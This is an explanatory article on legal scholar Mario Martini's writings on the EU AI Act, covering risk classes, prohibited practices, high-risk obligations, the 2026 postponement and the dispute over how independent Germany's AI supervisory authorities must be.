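# Mario Martini on the EU AI Act: risk rules, supervision and implementation in Germany

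## Who Mario Martini is and what he has written on the AI Act

Mario Martini is a German professor of public law who works mainly on administrative law and the regulation of digital technology. Since 2023 he has written on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. German lawyers call it the KI-Verordnung, or KI-VO. Martini assessed the draft in a book chapter, studied the Act's enforcement in Germany with Jonas Botta of the German Research Institute for Public Administration, and edits a commentary on the final text with Christiane Wendehorst, a civil lawyer at the University of Vienna.

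Martini wrote his doctoral thesis at Mainz on environmental law. According to Duncker & Humblot's author page *Mario Martini*, he completed his habilitation, the second thesis that German universities expect of a future professor, at Bucerius Law School in 2006, on how the state uses the market to steer distribution. He then taught in Munich until 2010 and later held a chair at the German University of Administrative Sciences Speyer, where he did most of his work on AI. He left Speyer in June 2024, though many references still place him there. He has been Professor of Law and Digitalization at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich since July 2024, according to the university's page *Prof. Mario Martini*. He remains deputy director of the research institute where Botta worked with him.

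### Proposals from before the Act

Martini had worked out a scheme for regulating algorithms before the European Commission published any draft of the AI Act. He published a journal article, *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* (2017), followed by a 400-page book, *Blackbox Algorithmus* (2019), which he wrote with the collaboration of Michael Kolain and Jan Mysegades. The black box of the title is both technical and legal, because outsiders can hardly trace how an artificial neural network reaches its results, and trade secrecy usually keeps them from seeing the program code. In May 2019 Martini condensed the book's proposals into an expert opinion for the federation of German consumer organisations, *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse* (2019).

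Martini started from a gap in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The GDPR obliges organisations to tell people about an automated decision and its logic, but on Martini's reading only where no human has a real part in the decision. The duty did not cover software that only prepares or supports a human decision. He proposed extending it to all software that is sensitive for fundamental rights, such as credit scoring or the program Austria planned to use to decide on support for unemployed people. He also wanted those affected to be told afterwards why the system decided as it did in their case. Private parties do not normally owe anyone an explanation for their contracts, but he justified an exception on the grounds that these systems detect correlations, not causes, and so make errors that a human would not. He kept this duty to give reasons narrow,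 and it would end where an explanation would expose source code or other people's data.

But he did not want to leave control to the people affected. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed that individuals be able to contest unverifiable or error-prone inferences that a system draws about them. Martini replied that nobody has a right to be seen in a particular way, and that a supervisory authority is better placed to test whether a model's assumptions are valid. Protection then depends on how capable and independent that authority is, the subject he took up with Botta five years later.

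The risk classes in the opinion come closest to the later AI Act. Software below a threshold of relevance for fundamental rights would need no additional control. Above the threshold, a state body would first estimate the risk of typical applications, such as scoring or data mining, and classify their sensitivity as high, considerable or low. An operator could then move an application into a lower class by reducing the danger, for instance by anonymising data or replacing personal data with synthetic data. The change would take effect only after the operator had demonstrated the reduction and the authority had confirmed it. For highly sensitive software, Martini suggested certification or an external audit, a technical interface giving the authority continuous access, and a duty to give reasons. For software that could endanger life or physical safety, such as that of a self-driving vehicle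 or a care robot, he thought that even official authorisation before marketing could be justified, as under medicines law.

The scheme depends heavily on the meaning of "sensitive", and Martini conceded that the legislature would have to define the word and leave the details to later rules. In his view, a commission of experts could propose exemptions but not decide on them, because Article 80 of the German constitution allows parliament to delegate rule-making to the executive but not to private bodies. For the same reason, a statute may refer to a fixed version of a private technical standard, but not to whichever version is current. Most of the scheme was for the EU to enact, because the GDPR largely bars member states from adding their own duties and because Martini expected stricter German rules to drive digital companies into more lenient member states.

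### The Data Ethics Commission

Martini was also advising the German government when he wrote the opinion. The Federal Ministry of the Interior's page *Data Ethics Commission* lists him among the sixteen members the government appointed on 18 July 2018. The commission began work in September 2018 and delivered its report in October 2019.

The Data Ethics Commission sorted algorithmic systems into five levels according to their potential for harm, meaning how likely and how severe the harm would be. Slides from IRDT (2021), a digital law institute in Trier, show the levels as a "criticality pyramid", with most systems at the bottom, where they need no regulation. According to a summary by the Federal Data Protection Commissioner (BfDI), the conditions for using a system and the means of controlling it increase with the possible damage. At the top level, where the damage would be unacceptable,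 the state should ban the application wholly or in part.

The pyramid clearly resembles Martini's own risk classes, but sixteen people were responsible for the report, so it would be wrong to credit him with the pyramid. Grading by risk was also not a new idea in 2019. Martini himself took it from older law on dangerous products and technologies.

### The AI Act in outline

The European Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021 as a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Ashkar and Schroeder, in *Das Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz der Europäischen Union*, point out that the proposal's division into risk levels survived into the text that the European Parliament passed in March 2024. Other parts changed considerably. The member states' governments reworked the definition of an AI system under the French and then the Czech presidency of the Council. In the final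 negotiations, Parliament wanted to prohibit facial recognition in public places and impose strict duties on the large models that underlie many applications. Several governments, including Germany's, resisted both. Parliament obtained duties for the models but had to accept that the police may use facial recognition in narrowly defined cases. The Act is dated 13 June 2024.

Article 1 of the AI Act aims for a functioning internal market, support for innovation, and a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights (reproduced in Universität Potsdam 2025). The Act takes its method from product safety law, which sets the requirements a product must meet before it can be sold. Such laws often leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Private bodies write these standards on a mandate from the European Commission, which later adopts them and publishes them in the EU's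 Official Journal (Wendehorst 2024). Wendehorst also counts the risk-based approach among the basic features of product safety law, which has long had catalogues of high-risk machinery and risk classes for medical devices. Martini's 2019 objection to private rule-making rested on the German constitution and does not carry over to EU law as it stands. But the underlying worry, that unelected experts decide how much protection people get, also applies to AI standards.

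The appliedAI Institute for Europe's study *Risky Business Safe Bets* counts four levels in the Act:

- **Prohibited practices** (Article 5), such as certain forms of manipulation and social scoring.
- **High-risk systems** (Article 6 onwards), which are either part of a product that EU law already regulates or serve a purpose in one of the areas in Annex III of the Act, for example employment or law enforcement.
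- **Systems with transparency duties** (Article 50), where people must learn, for instance, that they are dealing with a machine or looking at a deepfake.
- **Systems with minimal or no risk**, for which these special requirements do not apply.

The institute adds that it has no reliable figures yet on how German applications divide among the levels. A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can serve many different tasks. Its duties concern the model itself and the company that provides it, so they apply alongside the four levels.

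Most of the Act's detailed obligations concern high-risk systems. The provider is the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. It must manage risks, keep technical documentation and supply instructions for use, among other things. Before marketing, the system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the requirements. Martini and Botta (2024) stress in *Nationale KI-Aufsicht* that the provider usually carries out this check itself. They write that there is no "KI-TÜV", a reference to the associations that inspect cars in Germany. Under Martini's earlier scheme, a state body would have made the first classification and an authority would have had to approve any move to a lower class. The EU legislature instead fixed the high-risk areas in advance and left much of the checking to the companies.

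### Three publications on the Act

Martini is the sole author of the chapter on high-risk systems in Hilgendorf and Roth-Isigkeit's *Die neue Verordnung der EU zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2023), a volume on the Commission proposal with twelve contributors. He explains the draft's risk pyramid and criticises the catalogue of high-risk uses as uneven and incomplete. The negotiators later renumbered provisions (the transparency duties moved from Article 52 to Article 50) and added the chapter on general-purpose models. When Martini wrote, he could still ask whether systems without a fixed purpose should form an additional category. His criticisms from 2023 may therefore concern wording that no longer exists.

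The study with Botta appeared in May 2024, between Parliament's vote and the Act's entry into force. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, had commissioned it because the Act gave Germany only twelve months to name its supervisory authorities and the debate had barely begun. The foundation discussed the findings in March 2024 with people from politics, business, research and civil society. Martini and Botta recommended the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy, telecoms, post and rail networks, on condition that the legislature strengthen its independence. A version followed in the IT law journal MMR (2024, from page 630). Martini and Botta wrote both texts together, but Botta's later solo work is not evidence of Martini's opinion.

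Martini and Wendehorst's commentary *KI-VO* (2024) is by far the largest of the publications. The first edition came out on 20 September 2024, with 1,178 pages and sixteen annotators, including the two editors. Other annotators include Botta; Kolain, who had collaborated on *Blackbox Algorithmus*; and Paul Nemitz, who had sat with Martini on the Data Ethics Commission. A second edition followed in December 2025. According to the publisher's description, it covers the European Commission's 2025 guidance, such as that on prohibited practices and general-purpose models, and a ministry draft of the German implementing act, which names the authorities for the AI Act in Germany. An English version, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), was due in February 2026, and booksellers still listed it as forthcoming in January.

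German legal commentaries go through a statute article by article. They print each provision and then explain it phrase by phrase in numbered paragraphs, covering what its terms mean, how it relates to other laws and where lawyers disagree. Judges and officials consult commentaries when applying a rule, and courts cite them in their judgments. Commentaries are not binding, but they can carry considerable weight while a law is new and there are few judgments on it. Public bodies publish them too, such as the Rhineland-Palatinate media authority's commentary on the Act's definitions, Ukrow's *Verordnung der EU über Künstliche Intelligenz (KI-VO)* (2025).

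Early reviews were favourable, at least in the extracts a bookseller chose. Hans-Peter Schwintowski, writing in the journal EWeRK, thought the book had come out in close to record time, and the data protection journal DANA praised its clear structure and recommended it as a good introduction. The extract from the journal K&R is of little use as independent judgment, because its sentence on the editors' introduction matches the publisher's advertising word for word. The book now has a competitor, a 1,440-page work by Silvio Andrae and Jan Pohle, which is on a reading list from Universität des Saarlandes (2026).

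Editors of such a work recruit the annotators and oversee the structure, but each annotator is responsible for their own articles and may contradict a colleague. Lawyers therefore cite the annotator by name. "Wendehorst in Martini/Wendehorst, KI-VO, Art. 3 para. 64" refers to Wendehorst's view of the definitions, and other citations show that she also annotated Article 1. The publisher's list names the sixteen annotators without matching them to articles. A passage can be attributed to Martini only if his name appears on the annotation itself, since his name on the cover only identifies him as an editor.

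## Risk categories, prohibited practices and high-risk obligations

Martini's chapter in Hilgendorf and Roth-Isigkeit is about forty pages long, and more than half of it covers high-risk systems. It begins with the general risks of AI and the lessons of the GDPR, then works through the Commission proposal's risk pyramid from the top down. The volume's table of contents lists his objections as headings, without his reasoning or any amendments he suggested, but the headings are specific enough to compare with the adopted text.

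Martini and Botta cited these same pages on the risk-based approach when they described the adopted Act in 2024. They called the Act the world's first binding and democratically legitimated set of rules on AI. The Act draws on product safety law, most clearly in its definition of a high-risk system.

### How a system becomes high-risk

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. One is based on existing product law. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that an outside body must assess under EU law before sale, such as software that controls a lift's emergency brake. Martini's chapter separates products under the EU's older regulatory concept from those under its newer framework. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under the newer framework, such as toys and lifts. For cars and aircraft, which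 fall under the older concept, the EU must first write the requirements into the separate laws on those products.

The other route covers what Martini and Botta call stand-alone high-risk systems, meaning those intended for use in one of the eight areas in Annex III. The areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Martini groups education, employment and essential services together as the foundations on which people build their lives. Classification here depends on the intended purpose, not the technology. For example, a program that ranks texts by relevance needs no special treatment in a library catalogue, but becomes high-risk when its provider markets it for ranking job applications.

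The negotiators added an exception to the 2021 proposal's high-risk rules. Under Article 6(3), a system in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment that a human will make. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. The provider decides whether the exception applies and, under the 2024 text, must document its reasons and register the system.

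Martini's 2019 opinion had favored the opposite approach, both on software that merely prepares human decisions and on who may lower a system's risk class. The difference is probably small for his main examples, credit scoring and the Austrian program for unemployed people. Both profile individuals, so their providers could not use the exception.

### Martini's objections to the high-risk list

Martini called Annex III of the proposal a heterogeneous collection. The draft listed the safety of the water and electricity supply alongside exam marking, asylum applications and court rulings. This variety is not necessarily a flaw, but without a common principle it is hard to explain why other uses are left out. The adopted Act kept all eight areas and changed only the uses within them, so the objection also applies to the final text.

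He also found gaps in the list. The heading does not specify them, and they may differ from those other critics of the draft found. Ebers, Hoch and colleagues (2021), members of the Berlin-based Robotics and AI Law Society, described several in *The European Commission's Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act*. They said the list omitted systems that calculate insurance premiums, systems used in housing, and health applications that product law did not already cover. They also criticised the draft for covering police software only where it assesses individuals. This left out programs that predict where crimes will happen, which they argued can lead to over-policing and systemic discrimination. The final text added risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It did not add housing as a separate area, and its entries on policing still concern individuals.

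Martini also devotes a heading to the boundaries between the risk groups. Emotion recognition shows how difficult they are to draw. The 2021 proposal classed it as high-risk when police or migration authorities used it, and otherwise imposed only a duty to inform the people concerned. The final text draws the boundaries in more detail. It bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, treats most other uses as high-risk, and keeps the duty to inform.

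The longest part of Martini's criticism, about three pages, deals with the EU's competence to regulate the use of AI by state bodies. Ebers and colleagues had similar doubts. The proposal rested mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. The European Court of Justice had limited that power in its *Tobacco Advertising* ruling. Ebers and colleagues asked how a ban on certain systems in public authorities would remove any barrier to trade. They did not think the EU's separate competence for data protection was a sufficient basis either, because the bans mainly protect other fundamental rights. They added that rules on who must authorise facial recognition normally belong to national police law or criminal procedure.

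The EU legislature kept both legal bases, and Annex III still covers the police, border authorities and courts. But the final Act also excludes national security, whereas the draft excluded only military uses. This narrowed the area of conflict, but only the Court of Justice could settle the question of competence.

Martini also examined the substantive limits and procedure of the European Commission's power to extend the list (Article 7). Under the proposal, the Commission could add new uses only within the eight existing areas, and only if they were at least as risky as those already listed. Ebers and colleagues wanted to let the Commission add whole new areas, after transparent risk assessments and public consultation. The final text also lets the Commission modify and delete uses, but adding an area still requires legislation. A separate provision makes the classification somewhat less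 rigid by letting an authority demand corrections to a system that complies with the Act but turns out to be dangerous in a particular case. Martini discussed this provision, now Article 82, as Article 67 of the draft.

Martini raised systems without a fixed purpose as a possible additional category. They were a problem for the whole scheme because a classification by intended purpose cannot easily deal with them. The legislature added the chapter on general-purpose models and provided that anyone who puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use takes on the duties of a provider (Article 25). The final text changed more on this point than on any other in his chapter, although the arrival of widely used chatbots during the negotiations is a more likely cause than any single legal critique.

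Martin Ebers, the lead author of the society's paper, later extended his criticism beyond the list. Writing alone about the adopted Act, Ebers (2024) argues that risk-based regulation is the right approach but that important provisions do not really follow it. He thinks this can be fixed, because the Act contains enough tools for a properly risk-based application and laws for individual sectors could prevent inconsistency and over-regulation. Martini and Botta call the Act "risk-based" without this reservation, but their study was about supervision, so this is weak evidence that they disagreed with Ebers.

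### Prohibited practices

The proposal banned four practices: subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring by public authorities, and real-time biometric identification, such as facial recognition, by the police in public places. Martini's chapter covers them in about three pages, as the top level of the pyramid. The volume's detailed treatment of Article 5 is by Rostalski and Weiss (2023), in *Die verbotenen Praktiken im Bereich der Künstlichen Intelligenz [Art. 5 KI-VO-E]*. Their analysis and the suggestions in that part of the book on emotion recognition, biometric categorisation and AI in the courts are not evidence of Martini's views. It is unclear who annotated Article 5 in Martini and Wendehorst.

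Ebers and colleagues supported the idea of outright bans but saw many loopholes in the draft. They pointed out that its rules on manipulation defined neither a "subliminal technique" nor what it means to distort behaviour materially. The ban covered only practices intended to cause harm, most of which were probably already criminal. Nudging people into buying services they may not want would have remained lawful. They accepted this in part, because a general ban on such advertising would go too far and consumer law already prohibits some of it. They were more concerned about collective harm, which private lawsuits can hardly detect or remedy. A manipulative system that narrowly escaped the ban was also not automatically high-risk, so it could end up almost in the lowest risk category.

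The final wording of the ban on manipulation is broader. It covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and a system that distorts behaviour can fall under it even if nobody intended that effect. The harm must be significant but no longer has to be physical or psychological. Ordinary commercial nudging will still rarely meet these conditions.

The draft's ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities. Ebers and colleagues objected that this left private companies free to rate people, even for credit or housing. They also expected authorities to argue that a score had not been decisive. The final text dropped the restriction to public authorities.

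Facial recognition was more contested. Ebers and colleagues called for a general ban on biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, whether by the state or private companies, including later analysis of recordings. They thought the draft's exceptions were too wide, because the police could have searched for suspects in a long list of offences punishable by three years in prison, which they deal with routinely. The legislature raised the threshold to four years and shortened the list of offences, but kept the exceptions. Article 5 still does not ban real-time identification by private companies, which remains mainly a matter for data protection law.

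The 2024 text also bans four practices that the proposal did not. These are predicting, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime; building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately; recognising emotions at work and in education; and sorting people biometrically to infer sensitive characteristics such as religion or sexual orientation. The last two bans adopt part of what Ebers and colleagues had demanded. The European Commission cannot add further bans on its own. Ebers and colleagues considered proposing that it have this power but decided against it because a total ban has far-reaching consequences.

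### What providers of high-risk systems must do

The provider must manage risks for as long as the system is in use (Article 9). It identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and estimates how serious they are. It then takes measures against them and tests the system against criteria set in advance. The provider must be able to justify any remaining risk as acceptable.

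The provider must prepare the technical documentation (Article 11) before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. It describes how the system works, how the provider developed it and how it performed in tests, in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the system complies. The instructions for use (Article 13) are written for deployers, such as an employer or a public office. They explain the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, and how humans should oversee it. Further requirements concern the quality of training data, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

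The job applicant or borrower about whom the system helps to decide receives none of these documents. The proposal did little for such people. Under the final text, deployers of most Annex III systems must tell people when a system makes or helps to make decisions about them (Article 26(11)). A person seriously affected by such a decision can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86). These provisions brought the Act closer to what Martini had recommended in his 2019 opinion, before there was a draft, but the resemblance does not show that he influenced the text.

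### Conformity assessment

Martini and Botta describe conformity assessment as relying on self-regulation by providers. For most Annex III systems, the provider carries out an internal control under Article 43(2) and Annex VI. It checks its own quality management, compares the technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies that development and later monitoring match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, without having to show the documents to an outside body at this stage.

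Martini and Botta identify one exception among the stand-alone systems. An independent notified body may have to examine the provider's quality management and documentation if the system is for biometric identification, biometric categorisation or emotion recognition. Under Article 43(1), the provider may choose internal control instead if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards. If it has not, or if no such standards exist, the outside assessment is compulsory. If the system is for the police or for migration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

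For AI in regulated products, by contrast, the provider follows the procedure that product law already prescribes (Article 43(3)). A lift that needed an outside inspection before the Act still needs one, and the inspectors now check the AI requirements too. Ebers and colleagues had feared that a component might have to pass two assessments, one on its own and another as part of a machine. Legislators combined the procedures in the final text to try to prevent this.

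For software that can endanger life or physical safety, the Act is fairly close to Martini's 2019 scheme, because product law already requires some outside approval for many such products. It differs much more for software that threatens fundamental rights without injuring anyone. Martini wanted outside checks for this software too, but under the Act the provider of a hiring or credit-scoring system assesses the system itself, and an authority usually becomes involved only afterwards. This saves companies money and spares the state from inspecting every system in advance, but errors in a provider's assessment may go unnoticed until the system has affected people.

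A provider must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. The proposal set a higher threshold for systems already on the market when the rules take effect, which would be subject to the duties only after a significant change in design or purpose. Ebers and colleagues criticised this difference because it did not account for new security risks from outside the system. The 2024 text kept a similar rule for older systems, with a separate deadline for those that public authorities use.

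### The postponement of 2026

A presentation by CERTAIN (2025), a centre for trusted AI in the Saarland, shows the Act's original timetable. The bans applied from 2 February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Most other rules, including those for Annex III systems, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027.

The bans and the duties for general-purpose models started on time, but the high-risk rules did not. Bergt (2026) reported in the newspaper taz on 31 July 2026, in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*, that further rules would take effect that Sunday, while important ones had been postponed. The new rules included penalties and transparency duties, which now require providers to make AI-generated content recognisable to both machines and people, for example with a watermark.

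The taz loosely describes the remaining rules as a year away. The European Commission's amending proposal of November 2025, which began the postponement, set the latest starting dates at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the harmonised standards were not ready. Without them, providers would have had to interpret the requirements themselves, and providers of biometric systems could not have chosen internal control.

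The delay also affects which systems the high-risk rules will cover. If the exemption for older systems moves with the starting date, a hiring program put on the market in 2027 could remain exempt until its provider significantly changes the design.

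## What the Act requires of national authorities

Providers of high-risk systems mostly assess their own products, so enforcement depends on what public authorities do once a system is in use. The AI Act leaves most of this work to the member states. Martini and Botta attribute this to two principles of the EU treaties. The first, subsidiarity, allows the EU to act only where the member states could not achieve an aim equally well. The second lets member states choose which of their authorities enforce EU law, provided that the rules remain effective.

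### The EU level

The European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board, represents the member states. It advises them and the European Commission, and helps national authorities apply the Act uniformly. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supports national authorities when they work together across borders. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions when they use AI.

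The AI Office has gained importance since Martini and Botta described this structure. In 2024 they pointed to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law) suggesting that the AI Office should supervise an AI system if the same provider had also developed the general-purpose model behind it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, extends this exclusive competence to cases where system and model come from different companies in the same group, and to AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions apply, particularly where specialised authorities already supervise a sector.

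The AI Office therefore generally supervises a company that offers a chatbot based on its own model, while national authorities still supervise an unrelated employer that uses the chatbot. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act against such a provider, the AI Office has four months to say that it will or explain why it won't. Martini and Botta's statement that most supervision falls to the member states still holds for hiring or credit-scoring software from specialised companies, but it is less accurate for the most widely used AI products.

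### Three national tasks

Each member state needs at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, and a single body may fill both roles. Martini and Botta divide the work into approving notified bodies, monitoring the market and promoting innovation.

The notifying authority approves and monitors the notified bodies that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. Martini and Botta see the German inspection companies TÜV and Dekra as possible notified bodies. They reject handing supervision as a whole to private organisations, because high-risk systems affect fundamental rights too strongly.

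This task will probably be small at first, since few stand-alone systems need a notified body. David Roth-Isigkeit, a professor of public law at Speyer who co-edited the volume containing Martini's 2023 chapter, told a Bundestag committee hearing on 15 May 2024 that there were hardly any cases yet for formal outside assessment (transcript in *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024). The 2026 amendment allows bodies already approved under product law to also assess AI in regulated products, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

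The authority's main task is market surveillance. It draws most of its powers from the EU's general Market Surveillance Regulation of 2019, which covers many kinds of products. Providers must report serious incidents and malfunctions to the authority (Article 73). If it has grounds for an inspection, it can demand full access to the relevant data (Article 74(12)). Martini's 2019 scheme would have given the authority continuous access to highly sensitive software. Under the Act, an authority first needs a reason to inspect, and the provider of a discriminatory hiring program may not recognise any of its effects as a serious incident.

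Complaints can partly fill this gap. Lina Ehrig of the federation of German consumer organisations told the committee that consumers have a right to complain to the market surveillance authority. She asked for one office to be responsible for a complaint from beginning to end, so that authorities could not pass people back and forth.

If the authority finds a breach, it orders the company responsible to make the system comply with the Act, withdraw it from the market or recall it (Article 79). It can also impose fines (Article 99). One market surveillance authority in each country is the single point of contact for the public and for other authorities. Authorities from several countries can investigate together with the Commission.

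The authorities must also promote innovation. Their main instrument is the regulatory sandbox (Article 57), where companies test new AI systems under official supervision, in simulations or under real conditions. The 2024 text required every member state to have one within two years of the Act's entry into force. Data protection authorities take part when a test involves personal data. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office may also run a sandbox for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. National authorities may also advise companies, especially small ones, on how to comply.

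Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. Botta is more cautious about these tests. In *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), an expert statement to the Bundestag written without Martini, he warns that they pose particular risks to fundamental rights because no authority directly supervises them.

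### Staff and resources

Article 70(3) requires member states to give their authorities adequate money, technology and staff. The authorities need enough permanently available people who understand AI, data processing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. Each member state must review these needs every year and report to the Commission on staff and funding every two years.

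Martini and Botta attribute this long list to the Act's coverage of all industries. The same authority may have to examine both a health application and an algorithm that selects job applicants. They recommend a staff with varied training, specialised departments and, at first, secondments from other bodies such as the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency.

The Act sets no minimum budget. Lajla Fetic, a specialist in AI governance, told the Bundestag committee that the authority would need millions from the start. For comparison, she cited Germany's financial regulator, which spends several hundred million euros a year, but she left open whether AI supervision would cost nearly as much. The Nationaler Normenkontrollrat (2026), which checks the estimated costs of German draft laws, put the yearly cost of the government's draft at about 15.9 million euros for the federal administration and 33.1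 million for the sixteen federal states. It is hard to tell from these sums whether the authorities can recruit the specialists they need.

Many member states were late in setting up their authorities. They had to publish the authorities' contact details by 2 August 2025, and Germany missed the deadline. The 2026 amendment cites these delays and the missing standards as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

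### The case for complete independence

Under Article 70(1), national authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Martini and Botta conclude that this requires complete independence, their most contested claim about the Act. German administrative law distinguishes three kinds of supervision over an authority. *Fachaufsicht* covers whether its decisions are lawful and sensible, *Rechtsaufsicht* only whether they are lawful, and *Dienstaufsicht* whether its staff perform their duties. Complete independence excludes all three, so a minister could not give the authority any instructions.

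Martini and Botta begin with the Act's wording. The AI Board must be objective and impartial (Article 65(7)), but only the national authorities must be independent. Independence must therefore mean more than impartiality, but it could mean independence from the supervised companies rather than from the government.

They also rely on recital 159, which calls for complete independence where authorities supervise biometric systems, particularly those for law enforcement. Recitals help to interpret the articles but have no direct legal effect. *Recital 154*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers national authorities in general. It repeats the wording of Article 70(1) and does not include the word "complete". Martini and Botta attribute the difference to either a drafting error or a wish for special emphasis, and attach no legal significance to it. This is the weakest part of their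 argument, because a legislature that demanded complete independence for especially sensitive systems may have wanted less for the others.

The case law carries more weight. The EU Court of Justice interpreted independence strictly for data protection authorities in 2010 and 2012. Opponents could dismiss those rulings as a special case, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights itself guarantees independent supervision of data protection, so Martini and Botta also cite three later rulings from other fields. In these, the Court found that "independence", even without "complete", usually means that a public body can act entirely freely in relation to those it must be independent of, and is protected from instructions and outside influence.

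In one of these rulings, the Court held that Germany's Energy Industry Act violated EU law by allowing the federal government to regulate access to energy networks and the charges for it by ordinance. EU law required the energy regulator to be independent of the companies and free from political influence. The ruling shows that the strict approach extends beyond data protection. But the Court's formula can only be applied if it is clear from whom a body must be independent. The energy directives specified this, whereas Article 70(1) does not mention governments or companies. Botta, writing alone in 2026, takes the provision to cover both. This reading is plausible, but the other side disputes it.

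Finally, Martini and Botta argue from the drafting history. They say the 2021 proposal required only that member states organise their notifying authorities in a way that safeguarded objectivity and impartiality. The final text requires all national AI authorities to be independent. They infer that the legislature dealt with the question deliberately and, knowing the Court's rulings, would have said so if it had wanted a weaker standard. The change clearly raised the standard, but it does not show by how much. The EU's Digital Services Act, the 2022 law on online platforms, expressly requires complete independence, so the legislature also knew how to set that stronger standard explicitly.

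Martini and Botta concede that the opposite view is arguable, since the missing word could indicate a more limited autonomy, under which a ministry might still review the legality of decisions or supervise staff. The GDPR itself distinguishes between degrees of independence, giving national authorities complete independence but the European Data Protection Board, their joint body, only independence. Martini and Botta explain this partly by the Commission's right to take part in the Board's work, for which they find no parallel in the supervision of AI.

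Martini and Botta also warn that a member state that chooses the weaker standard risks infringement proceedings, in which the Commission takes it to the Court of Justice, and may then have to reorganise its authorities at considerable expense. This is a good reason for a cautious government to choose the stronger standard, even if the legal question is open. For Germany, however, giving authorities more independence than necessary is not automatically safe. Martini and Botta write that EU law justifies departures from the German constitution's usual ministerial control only as far as EU law strictly requires them.

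### The objections

Roth-Isigkeit, by contrast, told the Bundestag committee that Article 70(1) demands less than data protection law or the Digital Services Act and leaves national legislatures important political choices. On this reading, the three terms set standards of good administration, under which officials should decide on the facts, treat companies equally and have no personal stake in the outcome. A minister could still supervise them. The text partly supports him because it names objectivity as the purpose of independence and lacks the GDPR's express ban on taking instructions.

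Legal scholars remain divided over whether EU law requires complete independence. Botta lists Ann-Katrin Kaufhold and Katja Langenbucher in favour of this reading, and Roth-Isigkeit and a commentary by Beck and Irskens against it. *Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (Braun, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025), a paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin, also assumes that complete independence is required, but it does not discuss the opposing view and so adds little to the legal argument.

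A further objection rests on Article 74(8), a special rule for AI in law enforcement, border control, justice and democratic processes. In these areas, member states must appoint either a data protection authority or another authority under the conditions of the EU's directive on data protection in criminal matters. According to Braun and colleagues, those conditions include a separate annual public budget, members with experience in data protection, and qualifications laid down by law. This special rule would seem partly superfluous if every AI authority already had to be completely independent.

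Botta replies that Article 74(8) may only assign responsibility to authorities with expertise in data protection, without creating a separate level of independence. Sombetzki (2026), in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung*, a statement for AlgorithmWatch, treats both independence and expertise as essential in these areas. Sombetzki's view seems closer to the text, since the directive regulates independence in detail as well as qualifications. The inference from Article 74(8) is therefore a serious but not conclusive argument against Martini and Botta. The legislature could have wanted to add safeguards, such as the separate budget, to an independence that all authorities share.

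Botta also cites a comparison by Kaufhold and Langenbucher. The EU treaties call the European Central Bank independent and the Court of Auditors completely independent, yet lawyers understand the two guarantees in largely the same way. This weakens any argument that relies only on the absence of the word "completely", but it does not address the argument from Article 74(8), which relies on the structure of the Act.

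The democratic objection to complete independence rests on the German constitution, under which authority passes from voters to parliament, then to the ministries, and then to the officials who apply the law. Parliament can hold a minister responsible for an official's decision only if the minister has some control over it. Martini and Botta accept that complete independence weakens this chain, but consider the loss justified where EU law requires such independence. Because EU law takes precedence, the objection cannot settle what Article 70(1) means, but it is a good reason not to read a requirement of complete independence into an ambiguous text.

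In 2026 Botta gave the objection more weight than the joint 2024 study had. He still saw a serious risk that the Court would find Germany's arrangements unlawful, but he did not think it workable to make every market surveillance authority in the federal system completely independent. The study had envisaged one central authority doing most of the work, which would have made the loss of democratic control easier to contain. It is unknown whether Martini shares Botta's later assessment.

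Botta urged the German government to seek a clarification of Article 70(1) in the negotiations on the 2026 amendment, but none followed. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk page *Article 70*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks only the paragraph on advice to companies as amended. The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted the independence requirement. It could do so in infringement proceedings, or at the request of a national court if a company contests an authority's order.

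## Which German authority should supervise AI

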